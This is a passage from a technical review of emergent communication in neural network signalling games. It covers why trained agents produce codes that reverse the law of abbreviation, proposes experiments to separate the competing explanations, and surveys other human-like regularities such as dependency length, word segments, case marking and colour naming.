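| Alphabet size | All symbols equally likely at each step | All messages equally likely | Trained code (E) |
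|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 | 29.7 | 26.98 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 29.9 | 26.73 |
| 40 | 21.3 | 30.0 | 29.40 |
| 1,000 | 29.6 | 30.0 | 29.98 |

The trained codes are much closer to the theory's target, but the networks did not train with the theory's entropy term. They trained with a different bonus, which with 5 symbols should make the end symbol more probable in the middle of a long message and so tend to shorten it. Something else must have lengthened these codes. One possible cause is that the information comes late in the message, which makes stopping early riskier than running on. Training would then correct messages that randomly came out too short more than those that came out too long.

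The large number of possible long messages does not explain why the speaker favours them either, because the speaker picks one symbol at a time. With 5 symbols, about a fifth of its first attempts consist of the end symbol alone, even though that is only one of an enormous number of possible messages. If the speaker picked whole messages at random, it would nearly always pick long ones.

The uniform prior could help explain why all messages are long, but not why frequent inputs get longer messages than rare ones, because the prior is the same for every input. Frequent inputs count for more in the objective, but this raises the weight of their loss and their divergence equally, so the best balance between the two does not change.

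### A prior that the listener learns

Ueda and Taniguchi's remedy is to replace the fixed prior with one that the listener learns. Besides guessing the input, their listener predicts each symbol of the message from the symbols before it, as a language model does. Multiplying these predictions gives the prior probability of the whole message:

P(m) = P(m₁) · P(m₂|m₁) · P(m₃|m₁, m₂) · …

The divergence is smallest when these probabilities match how often the speaker sends each message across all inputs. The listener therefore learns what messages usually look like, and the objective penalizes the speaker for sending unexpected ones. The penalty is the message's surprisal, −log P(m), which is the sum of the surprisals of its symbols. The entropy of the speaker's choice offsets part of this penalty, and β weights both terms.

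Surprisal theory, which John Hale and Roger Levy proposed in the 2000s, gives the objective a psychological interpretation. It holds that words take more effort to process the less the reader or listener expects them. The speaker therefore has to balance how much a message tells the listener against how hard it is to process. This effort is the listener's, whereas a length penalty represents the speaker's effort. However, the evidence for surprisal theory concerns processing and does not necessarily apply to word length, which Pimentel and colleagues found to follow frequency more closely than surprisal in context.

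Ueda and Taniguchi tested the learned prior on word length with the same 1,000 inputs and length limit of 30 as in the 2019 experiments. They used alphabets of 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40 symbols, with 32 random starting points, and replaced the LSTMs in the speaker and listener with GRUs. More frequent inputs tended to get shorter messages, as the law predicts. They claim this only for moderate alphabet sizes, and did not test the alphabet of 1,000 symbols. The same prior also made the codes' word-like segments more meaningful by some measures.

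This evidence is encouraging but fairly limited. It consists of a smoothed plot of average length against frequency rank, without the randomisation test that Chaabouni and colleagues used. The word-length experiment also did not test the usual objective in the same networks. The new setup changed the prior, the architecture, the treatment of entropy and the training schedule together, so the experiment does not show which changes restored the law.

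The schedule matters because at β = 1 a perfect code scores no better than sending the same message every time. If the speaker always sends the same message, the listener can predict it perfectly, so the divergence is zero and the average loss is about 5.2. With a perfect code, the loss is zero, but each message is as improbable as its input, so the average divergence is 5.2. Researchers call the first outcome posterior collapse. To avoid it, Ueda and Taniguchi start with β far below 1 and raise it towards 1 while trying to keep the average loss under 0.3, which corresponds to a probability of about 74% for the correct input. They compare this schedule to the delayed length penalty in LazImpa.

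The same calculation shows that the learned prior does not directly penalize length. A listener that predicted perfectly would not be surprised by predictable padding, so a code with 30 symbols per message could score as well as the optimal code, provided that each input had its own message. Since even the anti-efficient code can achieve the best score, the law of abbreviation must come from imperfect predictions or from the course of training.

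The formula suggests how this could happen, though Ueda and Taniguchi do not make the argument. At the start of training, the listener expects all symbols equally, so each symbol in a 40-symbol alphabet has a surprisal of 3.69. The speaker's entropy cancels this penalty as long as the speaker also chooses at random. Once the speaker settles on particular symbols for an input, its entropy falls, but the listener may not yet have learned to expect them. Until it does, each of those symbols carries a penalty of up to 3.69β. This acts much like a penalty on length and could establish short messages for frequent inputs before the padding becomes predictable.

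Larger alphabets led to longer messages, which Ueda and Taniguchi attribute to the state of the networks before training. With 40 symbols, the untrained speaker and the listener's initial prior both give the end symbol a probability of only 1 in 40, so both initially favour long messages. Training may preserve this bias because the listener learns its prior from what the speaker sends. The researchers leave open how to design networks whose initial probability for the end symbol doesn't depend on alphabet size.

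## Where the explanations disagree and what would decide

The three explanations could all be partly true, but they imply different answers to some questions that experiments could settle, starting with whether penalizing long messages is enough by itself to produce the law of abbreviation.

### Is a length cost enough?

In 2019 Chaabouni and colleagues restored the law by charging the speaker for each symbol and leaving the listener alone. A year later Rita and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the first study, concluded that efficient codes emerge "only if both the speaker and the listener are modified". In their experiment, a length cost with a standard listener changed almost nothing. But the two set-ups differed in many ways:

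| | 2019 experiment | 2020 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per symbol | 0.5 throughout | rises with accuracy, at most 0.1 |
| Size of the listener's hidden state | 100 or 250 | 600 |
| Size of the speaker's hidden state | 100, 250 or 500 | 100 |
| Inputs per batch | 5,120 | 512 |
| Rounds of training | about 1.3 billion | about 77 million |
| Inputs identified in a successful run | more than 99% | more than 97% |
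| Messages with a standard listener | 7.22 symbols (E), law holds | close to 30 symbols, law reversed |

The size of the penalty per symbol probably matters a great deal. At 0.5, a pair of agents with a 30-symbol code does worse than a silent pair and would gain by abandoning the code, but at 0.1 it still does better. The break-even point is about 0.18, between the penalties used in the two experiments.

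The two costs also start at different times. A constant cost applies from the first round, before any symbol has a meaning, so the pair can learn to put the information in whatever short messages the speaker is still sending. The 2020 cost starts only when the pair already has a working code with its information at the end, so dropping the last symbol damages the message. At 0.1 per symbol, dropping it is worthwhile only if the listener's probability for the correct input falls by less than about 10%, whereas at 0.5 it can fall by up to 39%. If the 2020 cost switches off whenever accuracy drops, accuracy should fluctuate more than it does without a cost. Rita and colleagues measured about 50% more fluctuation, but the runs vary too much for this to be firm evidence.

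The effects of the other differences between the 2019 and 2020 experiments are less clear. Chaabouni and colleagues report that the listener's size affected performance considerably and that 100 worked best, a sixth of the size used in 2020. The rarest input came up about 170,000 times during training in 2019 and about 10,000 times in 2020. The looser success criterion can't explain the lack of short codes in 2020, since it would accept more of them.

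So the two results need not conflict. A heavy length penalty from the start can produce codes that follow the law with a standard listener, though more runs fail, while a light penalty that starts late seems to need an impatient listener. Rita and colleagues nearly say this in an appendix, where they note that the 2019 setting gave more efficient codes but less stable training. Their "only if" is too strong as a general claim, because standard listeners had already supported a nearly optimal code with 1,000 symbols and a length penalty of 1.

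Nobody seems to have tested the size of the length penalty separately from its timing. That would take two more runs of the same networks with a standard listener, one with a constant penalty of 0.1 and one with a penalty of 0.5 that starts late. If timing matters more, the constant 0.1 penalty should shorten the messages and the late 0.5 penalty should not. If size matters more, the results should be reversed.

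### Wasted symbols or wasted information?

A code can waste symbols by using more than it needs, or waste information by including things that don't help the listener. *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (2019) looks for wasted information in games where the listener may already know part of the answer. The speaker could pass on everything it sees or only what the listener lacks. Trained pairs came close to the minimum information needed, and their messages carried less when the listener already knew more.

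In the game with 1,000 inputs, the listener starts with no clue to the current input, and a successful speaker uses a different message for each one. The messages therefore carry about 7.5 bits on average whether they have 3 symbols or 30, although 30 symbols could carry about 153 bits. The listener needs all the information the messages carry, so the anti-efficient code's only waste is its extra symbols. This fits the finding that the listener relies on just a few symbols.

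Those few informative symbols also obey the law of abbreviation. The first explanation has trouble accounting for this, because the speaker isn't penalized for informative symbols either. The test may create part of this pattern. Suppose that replacing a symbol leaves the listener undecided between input 1 and input 900. Input 1 is 900 times more common, so a listener trained on these frequencies will choose it. The symbol then counts as informative if the message was for input 900, because the guess changes, but not if it was for input 1, because the guess stays the same. Frequent inputs would therefore seem to need fewer symbols even if their messages were built in the same way. Dividing the listener's probabilities by the input frequencies before reading off its guess would remove this bias.

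The explanations disagree most about padding, the symbols in a message that carry no information. If padding is neither penalized nor useful, a speaker should be as likely to drop it as to add it. Chaabouni and colleagues would answer that padding is useful because an untrained listener can tell long messages apart more easily. A simple test would be to teach a finished code to new listeners, once in full and once without the padding. If padding helps, they should learn the full messages faster.

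In Rita and colleagues' account, useless padding can persist because it comes before the information, so the speaker cannot remove it by stopping early. If so, new listeners might learn messages with the padding removed as quickly as the full ones. But this account does not explain why the messages grew in the first place.

According to the third explanation, the entropy bonus rewards the speaker for padding, but only while it chooses the padding at random. The long runs of a single symbol in finished codes may still fit this explanation, because experimenters switch off the speaker's randomness before they record a code, so it always emits its most probable symbol. Suppose that at some step one symbol has a probability of 4% and the other 39 share the rest equally. The speaker's entropy is then 3.685, out of a maximum of 3.689, so it earns almost the full bonus. When the code is recorded,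 however, the speaker always emits the 4% symbol at that step, and if the same symbol is ahead at the following steps, the result is a long run.

Neither the 2019 nor the 2020 study reports how random the speaker's choice of symbol still was at each position after training. Anyone with a trained speaker could measure this without training it further. Nearly random padding would support the third explanation, while padding that the speaker emits with near certainty would count against it.

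### How general is the finding?

The anti-efficient code, in which more frequent inputs get longer messages, has apparently been shown only with LSTMs. The most recent direct test of frequency against length seems to be Ueda and Taniguchi's in 2023, which used GRUs but only with their learned prior on word lengths.

Newer work is related to the question but doesn't answer it. The September 2026 simulation by Zhang and colleagues is about word order, in a language the networks had been taught. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, from January 2026, has the closest evidence on transformers. Its GPT models coined new words at every length limit when told to be efficient, but in ordinary language they did so only when limited to a single word. However, these models had already learned human languages, in which frequent words are short, and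 the experimenters set the length of the descriptions.

Chaabouni and colleagues left testing transformers trained from scratch to later work, and I have found no such test of the law. It would help because both arguments about the listener depend on the LSTM's memory, whereas a transformer can access every symbol of the message directly when it guesses. A transformer listener should reduce the padding if the LSTM's memory causes it, but the type of network should matter less if the cause is the training objective.

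Discrimination games, in which the listener picks the right input from a few candidates, offer some evidence about message length but none about the law of abbreviation. In the picture game of Rodríguez Luna and colleagues, messages without a length penalty had the maximum length even in a version where the shape's position didn't matter, leaving 18 objects to distinguish instead of 162.

That game is also evidence that the entropy bonus isn't the only cause of long messages. Rodríguez Luna and colleagues trained their speaker with Gumbel-Softmax, a method that replaces each discrete choice with a smooth approximation so that the speaker can learn from gradients too. They mention no entropy bonus, yet the messages were as long as possible. But Gumbel-Softmax also adds randomness, so the result doesn't rule out a role for exploration in general.

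Inputs with internal structure are common in this field. In their main experiment, Ueda and Taniguchi used 4,096 objects, each a combination of attributes, such as 2 attributes with 64 possible values each or 12 attributes with 2. Messages could vary in length up to 32 symbols. Ueda and Taniguchi analysed how the messages divided into word-like segments, but they did not relate message length to frequency in this experiment.

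Most later studies could not have tested the law, because each used messages of a single length. Ueda and Taniguchi observe that most work on signalling games since 2019 has used messages of one symbol or of a fixed length. Boldt and Mortensen (2024), in *ELCC*, found 43 papers with minor variations of the signalling game in a search they call brief and incomplete, but only a handful of studies have compared message length with frequency.

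*ELCC* collects 73 sets of messages from seven published systems. For each set, Boldt and Mortensen list the average message length, its spread, several measures of entropy and whether there is an end symbol, but no measure that connects length with frequency. Most of the sets are unsuitable for testing the law of abbreviation anyway. In 45 of them, from navigation and conversation games, each line joins all the messages of an episode, so a long line may only mean that the listener took a long route. Another 15 come from the simplest signalling game, where all inputs are equally common. The remaining 13 come from games with photographs, shared concepts or populations of networks. In these, one could count how often each complete message recurs, as linguists do with words, and compare this with its length, provided that the lengths vary.

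Five of those 13 sets come from a game that pairs a random speaker with a random listener in each round. Researchers have studied such populations mainly to see whether they develop more systematic languages, and *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* uses its population experiments to study that question too. There is no known test of the law in a population. A useful test would regularly replace trained listeners with new ones. If long messages persist because they are easier for untrained listeners, speakers in that test should keep their messages long.

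### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The most direct way to decide between the explanations is to independently vary the entropy bonus, the length penalty, when the listener guesses, and the noise in the speaker's memory. Two settings for each would give 16 conditions. An alphabet of 10 symbols would suit this experiment because messages then average just under 10 symbols before training and nearly 27 after it, so a long code must have grown during training.

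The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone is true. "Law" means that frequent inputs get shorter messages, "reversed" that they get longer ones, and "none" that frequency and length are unrelated. The speaker and listener explanations make the same predictions with and without the entropy bonus.

| Length cost | Listener guesses | Speaker noise | Speaker explanation | Listener explanation | Objective explanation, no bonus | Objective explanation, with bonus |
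|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | at the end | no | long, reversed | long, reversed | medium, none | long, none |
| 0 | at the end | yes | shorter, law | long, reversed | medium, none | long, none |
| 0 | after each symbol | no | long, reversed | medium, law | medium, none | long, none |
| 0 | after each symbol | yes | shorter, law | medium, law | medium, none | long, none |
| 0.5 | at the end | no | short, law | long, reversed | short, law | long, none |
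| 0.5 | at the end | yes | short, law | long, reversed | short, law | long, none |
| 0.5 | after each symbol | no | short, law | short, law | short, law | long, none |
| 0.5 | after each symbol | yes | short, law | short, law | short, law | long, none |

In the speaker column, memory noise counts as a kind of effort. The last column is based on a literal reading of Ueda and Taniguchi's formula. With an alphabet of 10 symbols, their implicit prior favours short messages only if the length penalty exceeds 2.2 per symbol, so a penalty of 0.5 should change little.

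Earlier experiments with 40 symbols covered three of these conditions, all with the bonus and without noise, and each explanation fails in at least one. With no length penalty and one guess at the end, the codes reverse the law, which the objective explanation doesn't predict. With a penalty of 0.5 and one guess at the end, messages are short and obey the law, contrary to both the listener and objective explanations. When the listener guesses after each symbol, the law appears without any penalty, contrary to the speaker explanation. None of the three explanations is sufficient alone, and the remaining conditions would show how they combine.

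Running the basic game without the bonus would be the most informative of these tests. If messages still grow to nearly 30 symbols, the bonus isn't needed to make them long, and the way the listener learns becomes the most likely cause. If they stay near 10, the bonus makes them long, and a listener that waits for the whole message and the lack of a length penalty explain only why long messages don't get shorter.

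Combining listener guesses after each symbol with memory noise or a length penalty would test the proposed mechanisms. Ueda and Washio think that memory noise works by making late symbols unreliable, which pushes information towards the start of the message. Having the listener guess after each symbol also moves information earlier, so adding noise should then shorten messages only a little. If noise shortens them much further, it probably penalizes length directly. If Rita and colleagues are right that early information makes messages safe to shorten, a length penalty of 0.5 should cause fewer failed runs when the listener guesses after each symbol.

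Failed runs could spoil the comparison. Without the bonus, many speakers may stop exploring too early, and strong memory noise made most of Ueda and Washio's runs fail. Their game with 256 inputs would be safer than the one with 1,000, and the results should include message lengths from the failed runs too.

The "reversed" entries in the table give the speaker and listener explanations too much credit, because they come from what experimenters observed in the basic game. Neither account clearly explains why frequent inputs should get the longest messages. If the reason is that frequent inputs have had more training, messages for rare inputs should become as long when training continues. Recording message lengths throughout a much longer run of the basic game would test this.

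## Which pressures other human-like regularities have needed

Human languages have many regularities besides the tendency for frequent words to be short, and researchers have looked for several of them in languages that neural networks invent or use. If most of these regularities appear simply because two networks have to understand each other, the anti-efficient code is an exception with its own causes. If most need additional pressures, the basic communication game probably lacks something more general that shapes human language.

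Galke and Raviv favour the second view in their review *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*. They argue that networks' languages initially lacked many human features, and that most of the differences disappeared once researchers added suitable constraints. Every game includes pressure to be understood, because that is the training objective. Researchers have to add other human pressures, including the effort of speaking, limited memory, and the need for each new generation to learn the language.

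### Keeping related words close

In "Anna threw out the chair that her brother had bought in Lisbon", the word *out* comes right after *threw*. If it came at the end of the sentence, nine words would separate the two. Linguists call the link between two such words a dependency. When the grammar allows more than one order, speakers tend to pick the one that keeps dependencies short, though the tendency is weaker in languages that put the verb last, such as Korean and Turkish. The usual explanation is that it takes effort to keep a word in mind until the word it links to arrives.

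In a 2018 experiment by Fedzechkina and colleagues, people who learned an invented language also shifted it towards short dependencies. Zhang and colleagues built a version of that experiment for networks. The networks don't invent the language. They learn it from examples, then use it with each other, and trial and error can change it at that stage. The subject and object can come in either order, and one of them has a three-word modifier. Leaving out the markers that show which noun is the subject, the options look like this:

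| Language | Sentence | Distance from verb to each noun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb first | chase Tom Jerry by frozen river | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| Verb first | chase Jerry by frozen river Tom | 1 and 5 | 6 |
| Verb last | frozen river by Jerry Tom chase | 2 and 1 | 3 |
| Verb last | Tom frozen river by Jerry chase | 5 and 1 | 6 |

The examples contained short and long dependencies in equal numbers, and the networks used both equally after learning from them, so any later preference came from communication. The speaker also received each meaning as an unordered set. In the 2019 study of word order by Chaabouni and colleagues, networks had favoured short dependencies, but their inputs were sequences, so they may just have kept the input's order.

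In the first experiment, the modifier belonged to the subject in half of the scenes and to the object in the other half. Each of the 20 pairs settled on one word order for all scenes, with the subject first in some pairs and the object first in others. A fixed order gives short dependencies in only half of the scenes, so their share stayed near 50%. Hiding a tenth of the words from the listener made no clear difference. The speaker could have kept dependencies short only by changing the order from scene to scene, as people in the 2018 experiment did.

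The second experiment removed this conflict by giving modifiers only to the subject, so a fixed order could also keep dependencies short. In the verb-first language, the share of short dependencies rose to 89%, and 38 of 40 pairs came to favour them. In the verb-last language, the networks came to favour long dependencies. In both languages, they tended to put the short phrase before the long one, which shortens dependencies only if the verb comes first. Zhang and colleagues suspect that starting with a short phrase is easier for the speaker, but they did not check this by examining the networks' internal states.

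They then added noise for the listener, a speaker with half as many units in its hidden layer, or both. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the final share of short dependencies:

| Added constraint | Verb first | Verb last |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of words hidden from the listener | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Smaller speaker | +8.6 | −2.5 (no clear difference) |
| Both | +10.7 | −2.5 (no clear difference) |

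Zhang and colleagues conclude that both constraints tend to strengthen the habit of starting with the short phrase. This fits the smaller speaker, which at the halfway point had lowered the share of short dependencies in the verb-last language by 9 points. But noise made short dependencies more common in that language and so weakened the habit. Noise alone moved both languages about 6 points towards the human pattern, as expected if a listener that misses words benefits from having related words nearby. The effect was far too small to reverse the preference in the verb-last language.

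The effect of the smaller speaker should also be interpreted cautiously. The researchers chose this size after comparing three, partly because its word orders differed from the larger network's, so the experiment was likely to show a difference. The results also depend on the type of network. GRUs, too, started with the short phrase in the verb-last language, but in the verb-first language they used both orders about equally on average, with or without noise.

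Only the third experiment produced short dependencies in both languages. It used an impatient listener, which guesses the meaning after every word. Compared with a standard listener, this raised the final share of short dependencies by 35 percentage points in the verb-first language and 48 in the verb-last language. Adding noise made no further difference by the end.

A reward for early information does not readily explain this result. In the verb-last language, starting with the short noun gives the listener that noun four words sooner and delays each of the next four words by one. There are ten possible nouns, four prepositions, and three options for each of the two remaining words. If the options for each word are equally likely, the early noun lowers the loss, summed over all guesses, by 4 × ln 10, or 9.2, while the delays raise it by 5.9. The unequal noun frequencies in the experiment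 narrow this gap but should not reverse it. A listener with perfect memory would do better with the short noun first, but the pairs used the opposite order.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that keeping the verb and its nouns together reduces the listener's uncertainty as it reads. Imperfect memory may be part of the reason, because the impatient listener has to guess the first noun again after every later word, and a simple recurrent network may gradually lose track of it. This explanation would be quite close to the one for human speakers, but nobody has tested it in these networks.

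The third experiment also used larger networks and slower learning than the second. In the verb-last language, the impatient pairs' final share of short dependencies was 48 points higher than the standard pairs' share, which therefore was at most 52%. The standard pairs were probably near an even split, so the habit of starting with the short phrase had apparently not developed under these settings. Impatience can therefore create a preference for short dependencies, but the experiment does not show that it can overcome an established habit. The researchers also could not train impatient listeners on the full range of scenes, where a fixed word order competes with short dependencies. The preference was stronger in the verb-last language, whereas it is weaker in human verb-last languages.

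### Where one word ends and the next begins

After the letters *administrat*, an English reader can expect *i* or *o*, but after the whole word *administration* the next word could begin with almost any letter. The linguist Zellig Harris noticed in 1955 that the number of possible next sounds tends to rise at the end of a word. The modern version of his scheme measures the uncertainty with branching entropy:

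BE(s) = −Σ P(a|s) log₂ P(a|s)

Here s is the string so far, and the sum covers every symbol a that could come next. Branching entropy usually falls as a string gets longer, because more context makes the next symbol easier to predict. A program can therefore look for word boundaries in text without spaces by marking the points where the entropy rises.

Even a meaningless string can have such rises, so finding boundaries in an emergent code does not show that it has words. Ueda, Ishii and Miyao (2023) proposed three indirect checks for games whose inputs are combinations of attributes, such as colour and shape:

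- Messages should have more boundaries when the inputs have more attributes.
- The code should have more distinct segments when each attribute has more possible values.
- Similar inputs should have similar messages, and this should be clearer when one compares whole segments than when one compares single symbols. In English, the word *apple* relates to a kind of fruit, but its individual letters do not.

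Ueda and Taniguchi report that codes trained with the usual objective failed all three checks. They tried again with the message prior that the listener learns, using 8 ordinary symbols, an end symbol and 16 runs per setting. These codes passed the first two checks but failed the third, although similar inputs got more similar messages than before, whether one compared segments or symbols. Ueda and Taniguchi suspect that the networks spell the same segment in several ways.

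They also tested a fixed prior that makes short messages more probable, which is equivalent to a length penalty. It passed none of the checks, so a preference for short messages is apparently not enough to produce word-like segments. To explain the learned prior's results, they tentatively suggest that the listener needs some unexpected symbols to learn each attribute, while the prior rewards the speaker for keeping the rest predictable. They acknowledge that this doesn't fully explain why the uncertainty should come in bursts.

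Passing both checks is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the checks were not independent. Ueda and Taniguchi always used 4,096 inputs, so settings with more attributes had fewer values per attribute. If segments became shorter as the number of attributes grew, messages would have more boundaries and fewer possible segments. The codes could then pass both checks without any segment standing for an attribute.

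A code can also fail such checks and still resemble human language. In *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication*, Gilberti, Storks and Dai (2025) tried two automatic ways of finding segments, one of them Harris's scheme, on samples of Spanish and Arabic verb forms. By their measure, up to 76% of the Spanish samples had meaningful segments, but at most 8% of the Arabic ones did. Arabic often places vowels between the consonants of a root, so the parts of a word are not continuous strings.

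### Marking who did what to whom

English speakers know who is chasing whom in "the dog chases the cat" from the word order. Other languages show this with case markers, such as noun endings, and can leave the order freer. Languages tend to rely on one method or the other, which linguists call a trade-off between word order and case marking.

Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef (2023) studied this trade-off with the two-stage method that Zhang and colleagues later adopted. Their networks learned artificial languages that described an action, the one doing it and the one affected by it, then used them to communicate. Zhang and colleagues report that a human-like trade-off appeared during communication without a built-in bias towards it. Galke and Raviv also cite this result as a regularity that does not seem to need a specific added constraint. Lian and colleagues extended the work to groups in 2024.

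The need to be understood can explain half of the trade-off. If word order is free and the speaker omits the markers, the listener can't tell the chaser from the chased, so the loss rises. It's less obvious why a language with fixed order should lose its markers, since redundant ones do no harm and the speaker isn't penalized for producing them. One reason may be that a consistent language is easier to use. In Zhang and colleagues' second experiment, pairs communicated about 8 percentage points less accurately if their language mixed two word orders than if it used one. Networks might drop an optional marker for the same reason, even without a penalty for producing it.

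But the same tendency can work against the trade-off. In Zhang and colleagues' first experiment, both nouns were always marked, so the pairs did not need word order to identify the subject, yet they still fixed the order. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may not regularize word order so strongly when case markers are available.

The networks in these experiments began with a language designed by the researchers, so the trade-off shows how communication changes an existing system, not that networks would invent case markers. There is some evidence that communication matters for people too. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Smith and Culbertson, who found that learning a language was not enough to produce efficient case marking and that people also had to use it to communicate.

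### Naming colours

Colour naming is the best candidate for a kind of efficiency that needs no added penalty. Languages differ in how finely they divide the colours. For example, English uses *blue* for both light and dark blue, while Russian has a separate basic word for each. More words let speakers be more precise but make the system more complex. An efficient system is as precise as possible for its level of complexity.

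Researchers often measure this balance with 330 colour chips from an international survey of colour words. They look for the naming system that minimizes

I(M;W) − β · I(W;U)

M is the colour the speaker has in mind, represented as a probability distribution around a chip because people cannot distinguish neighbouring shades perfectly. W is the word, and U is the chip the listener has to identify. I(M;W) measures complexity as the information that words carry about the speaker's meaning. I(W;U) is the information they give the listener about the chip, and β is the weight placed on it. The best system uses one word for everything when β is low and a separate word for every colour when β is very high.

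Human systems tend to be close to the best possible balance. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik describe a study of Nafaanra, a language of Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, whose colour naming stayed nearly optimal as it gained colour words over 40 years. Chaabouni and colleagues found in 2021 that neural networks communicating about colours also develop efficient naming systems.

This does not contradict what they found about message length two years earlier. As Ueda and Taniguchi point out, every message in the colour game is a single symbol, so its length cannot vary. The measure of complexity also ignores length, so by that measure the anti-efficient code is no more complex than the optimal one. Colour naming adds to the evidence that networks can use information economically without being explicitly trained to, but it does not show that they would use few symbols.

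In the colour game, a speaker can also use one word for several neighbouring shades and still be roughly understood, because those shades resemble each other. The 1,000 inputs in the abbreviation game have no such similarities, so a speaker that used one message for several of them would often mislead the listener.

Later work suggests that efficient colour naming does not require communication. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier tested this with iterated learning, in which each generation learns from the output of the one before. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik report that either iterated learning or communication can produce efficient systems, but the two together produce the most human-like ones. So efficiency by this measure is a fairly weak test of whether a system resembles human language.

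The measure leaves out the forms of words, which matter when comparing systems of number words. Systems such as the English one name every number in their range exactly, so they are all equally informative. Denić and Szymanik (2024) therefore compared them by how many basic words each system has and how complex its expressions are on average, giving more weight to numbers that people need more often. Human systems balance the two almost as well as the best artificial ones. Silvi and colleagues (2025) found that pairs of agents trained by trial and error can reach a similar balance, but the researchers gave the agents a grammar for combining number words.

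### Building words from parts

Many languages change the form of a word to show things like tense or number, which linguists call inflection. English usually adds an ending, as in *played*, but sometimes changes the middle of the word, as in *sang*. One form can also combine several grammatical meanings, which linguists call fusion. The Spanish ending *-amos*, for example, indicates the present tense and that the subject is "we".

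Gilberti and colleagues designed a signalling game in which one attribute has 42 values, like a set of verb roots, and the others have only a few, like tense and person. They gave the speaker 8 distinct symbols and limited messages to a length of 9. Single symbols could not name all 42 roots, so the game's design forced the speaker to combine symbols, much as human languages build words from a small set of sounds.

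They first asked whether the networks would join continuous parts, as *played* joins *play* and *-ed*. They measured this with byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges the most common pair of neighbouring units into a longer unit. If messages consist of reusable continuous parts, it should divide them into fewer units. Codes from the basic game varied widely. The researchers then penalised the speaker for placing two even-numbered or two odd-numbered symbols next to each other, to represent sound combinations that are hard to pronounce.

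| Values per attribute | Units per message, no penalty | Units per message, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 16, 16, 16 | 3.82 | 3.53 |
| 42, 2, 3 | 3.26 | 2.34 |
| 42, 2, 2, 2 | 2.69 | 2.33 |
| 42, 6 | 2.69 | 2.33 |

Gilberti and colleagues conclude that ease of pronunciation favours joining continuous parts, but they also mention that the penalty may merely have made the messages easier to compress. This is a serious problem because, if even and odd symbols must alternate, only 32 of the 64 possible pairs of symbols can occur. Those pairs become more common, so byte-pair encoding would tend to find longer units even in random messages. Applying the same measure to random messages that alternate even and odd symbols would show how much of the drop is related to meaning.

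The evidence that the units carry meaning is also weak. The researchers measured how closely each unit relates to one attribute and compared this with the same figure for single symbols. A ratio above 1 is supposed to indicate meaningful units, and the emergent codes averaged above 1 in every setting. But artificial codes with random messages averaged 8.3, higher than the emergent codes in most settings.

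Fusion appeared without the pronunciation penalty. To detect it, Gilberti and colleagues treated two attributes as one and checked whether similarities between messages then matched similarities between meanings more closely. In the game with 42 roots and two smaller attributes, treating the two smaller attributes as one gave the best match in 6 of 8 codes. Human languages also fuse grammatical meanings with each other much more often than with a root. *Went*, which fuses *go* with the past tense, is an example of the rarer kind.

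Merging the attributes with 2 and 3 values means learning 6 combined forms instead of 5 separate ones, while merging the roots with either attribute would require 84 or 126. The networks may therefore fuse the small attributes because there is less to learn. If all three pairs were equally likely to give the best match, the pair of small attributes would do so in at least 6 of 8 codes about 2% of the time, so the result is suggestive but rests on few runs. In this game the average match was no better after merging, so the fusion was at most partial.

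### How general is the need for added pressures?

The review's general claim draws on three cases, including the law of abbreviation and compositional structure, where parts of a message stand for parts of its meaning, as in *small cats*. Networks seemed to develop this structure inconsistently, and it did not seem to help them describe new inputs. Researchers made it more reliable by regularly resetting some networks to random weights, which favours codes that new learners can pick up easily.

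But Galke and Raviv describe a later analysis by Conklin and Smith, who traced much of the problem to how researchers measured compositional structure. The usual measure gives a low score to a code that has several forms for the same meaning, even if the code is otherwise systematic. Galke and Raviv accept that there was probably no real mismatch, so this case gives little support to the claim that the networks lacked a human constraint.

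The remaining regularity is that larger groups of people tend to develop more systematic languages, perhaps because nobody can remember the habits of every partner. Larger groups of neural networks did not show this effect at first. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022) partly recovered it by letting the networks learn at different speeds, and Michel and colleagues (2023) recovered it by pairing each speaker with a listener so that together they acted as one agent. Both changes made the networks more like a human community without making communication take more effort.

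Galke and Raviv chose cases in which researchers had already resolved the apparent mismatch with human language, so their review shows that added constraints can help, but not how often they are needed. Fusion, efficient colour naming and the trade-off between word order and case marking all appeared without a special penalty. But adding a human-like constraint does not guarantee a human-like result, since neither a noisy listener nor a smaller speaker produced a consistent preference for short dependencies.

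Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik distinguish pressures that are sufficient for a regularity from pressures that are necessary for it. Most of these experiments show only that a pressure is sufficient in a particular game. To show that it is necessary, researchers would have to remove it, keep the other plausible pressures, and see whether the regularity disappears.

Dependency length, like word length, needed added pressure to become human-like, and in the verb-last language the networks again began by doing the opposite of what people do. An impatient listener helped in both cases. Rita and colleagues combined it with a length cost to obtain short messages that follow the law of abbreviation. For dependencies, it worked without a length cost, which could not have helped because both word orders contain the same number of words.

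The plain game seems to be enough to produce regularities that help the listener identify the input or make the code easier to learn. It does less well with regularities that save time or effort that is not part of the training objective.

| Regularity | In the plain game | Added pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter forms for frequent meanings | reversed | length cost, alone or combined with an impatient listener | law of abbreviation holds |
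| Short dependencies | no consistent preference | impatient listener | short in both languages, on a reduced range of scenes |
| Word-like segments | failed all three checks | learned message prior | passed two checks |
| Trade-off between word order and case marking | present, in languages the networks had been taught | none | – |
| Efficient colour naming | present, with one-symbol messages | none needed; iterated learning also tested | most human-like with both learning and communication |
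| Words made of continuous parts | varied | penalty on certain symbol pairs | fewer units per message, possibly because of the measure |
| Fusion of grammatical meanings | present in most codes of one game | none | – |
| Compositional structure | apparently inconsistent | regular resetting of networks | more reliable |
| More systematic codes in larger groups | absent | different learning speeds, or linked speakers and listeners | partly or fully recovered |

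## Whether human-like statistics make a code readable

The LazImpa code comes close to human word lists in average message length and in how unevenly it uses its symbols, but a person shown one of its messages would not know what it means. An emergent code can resemble human language statistically, help prepare a language model to learn human text, or be understandable to people, but having one of these properties does not guarantee the others.

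### Why a human-like code might be easier to read

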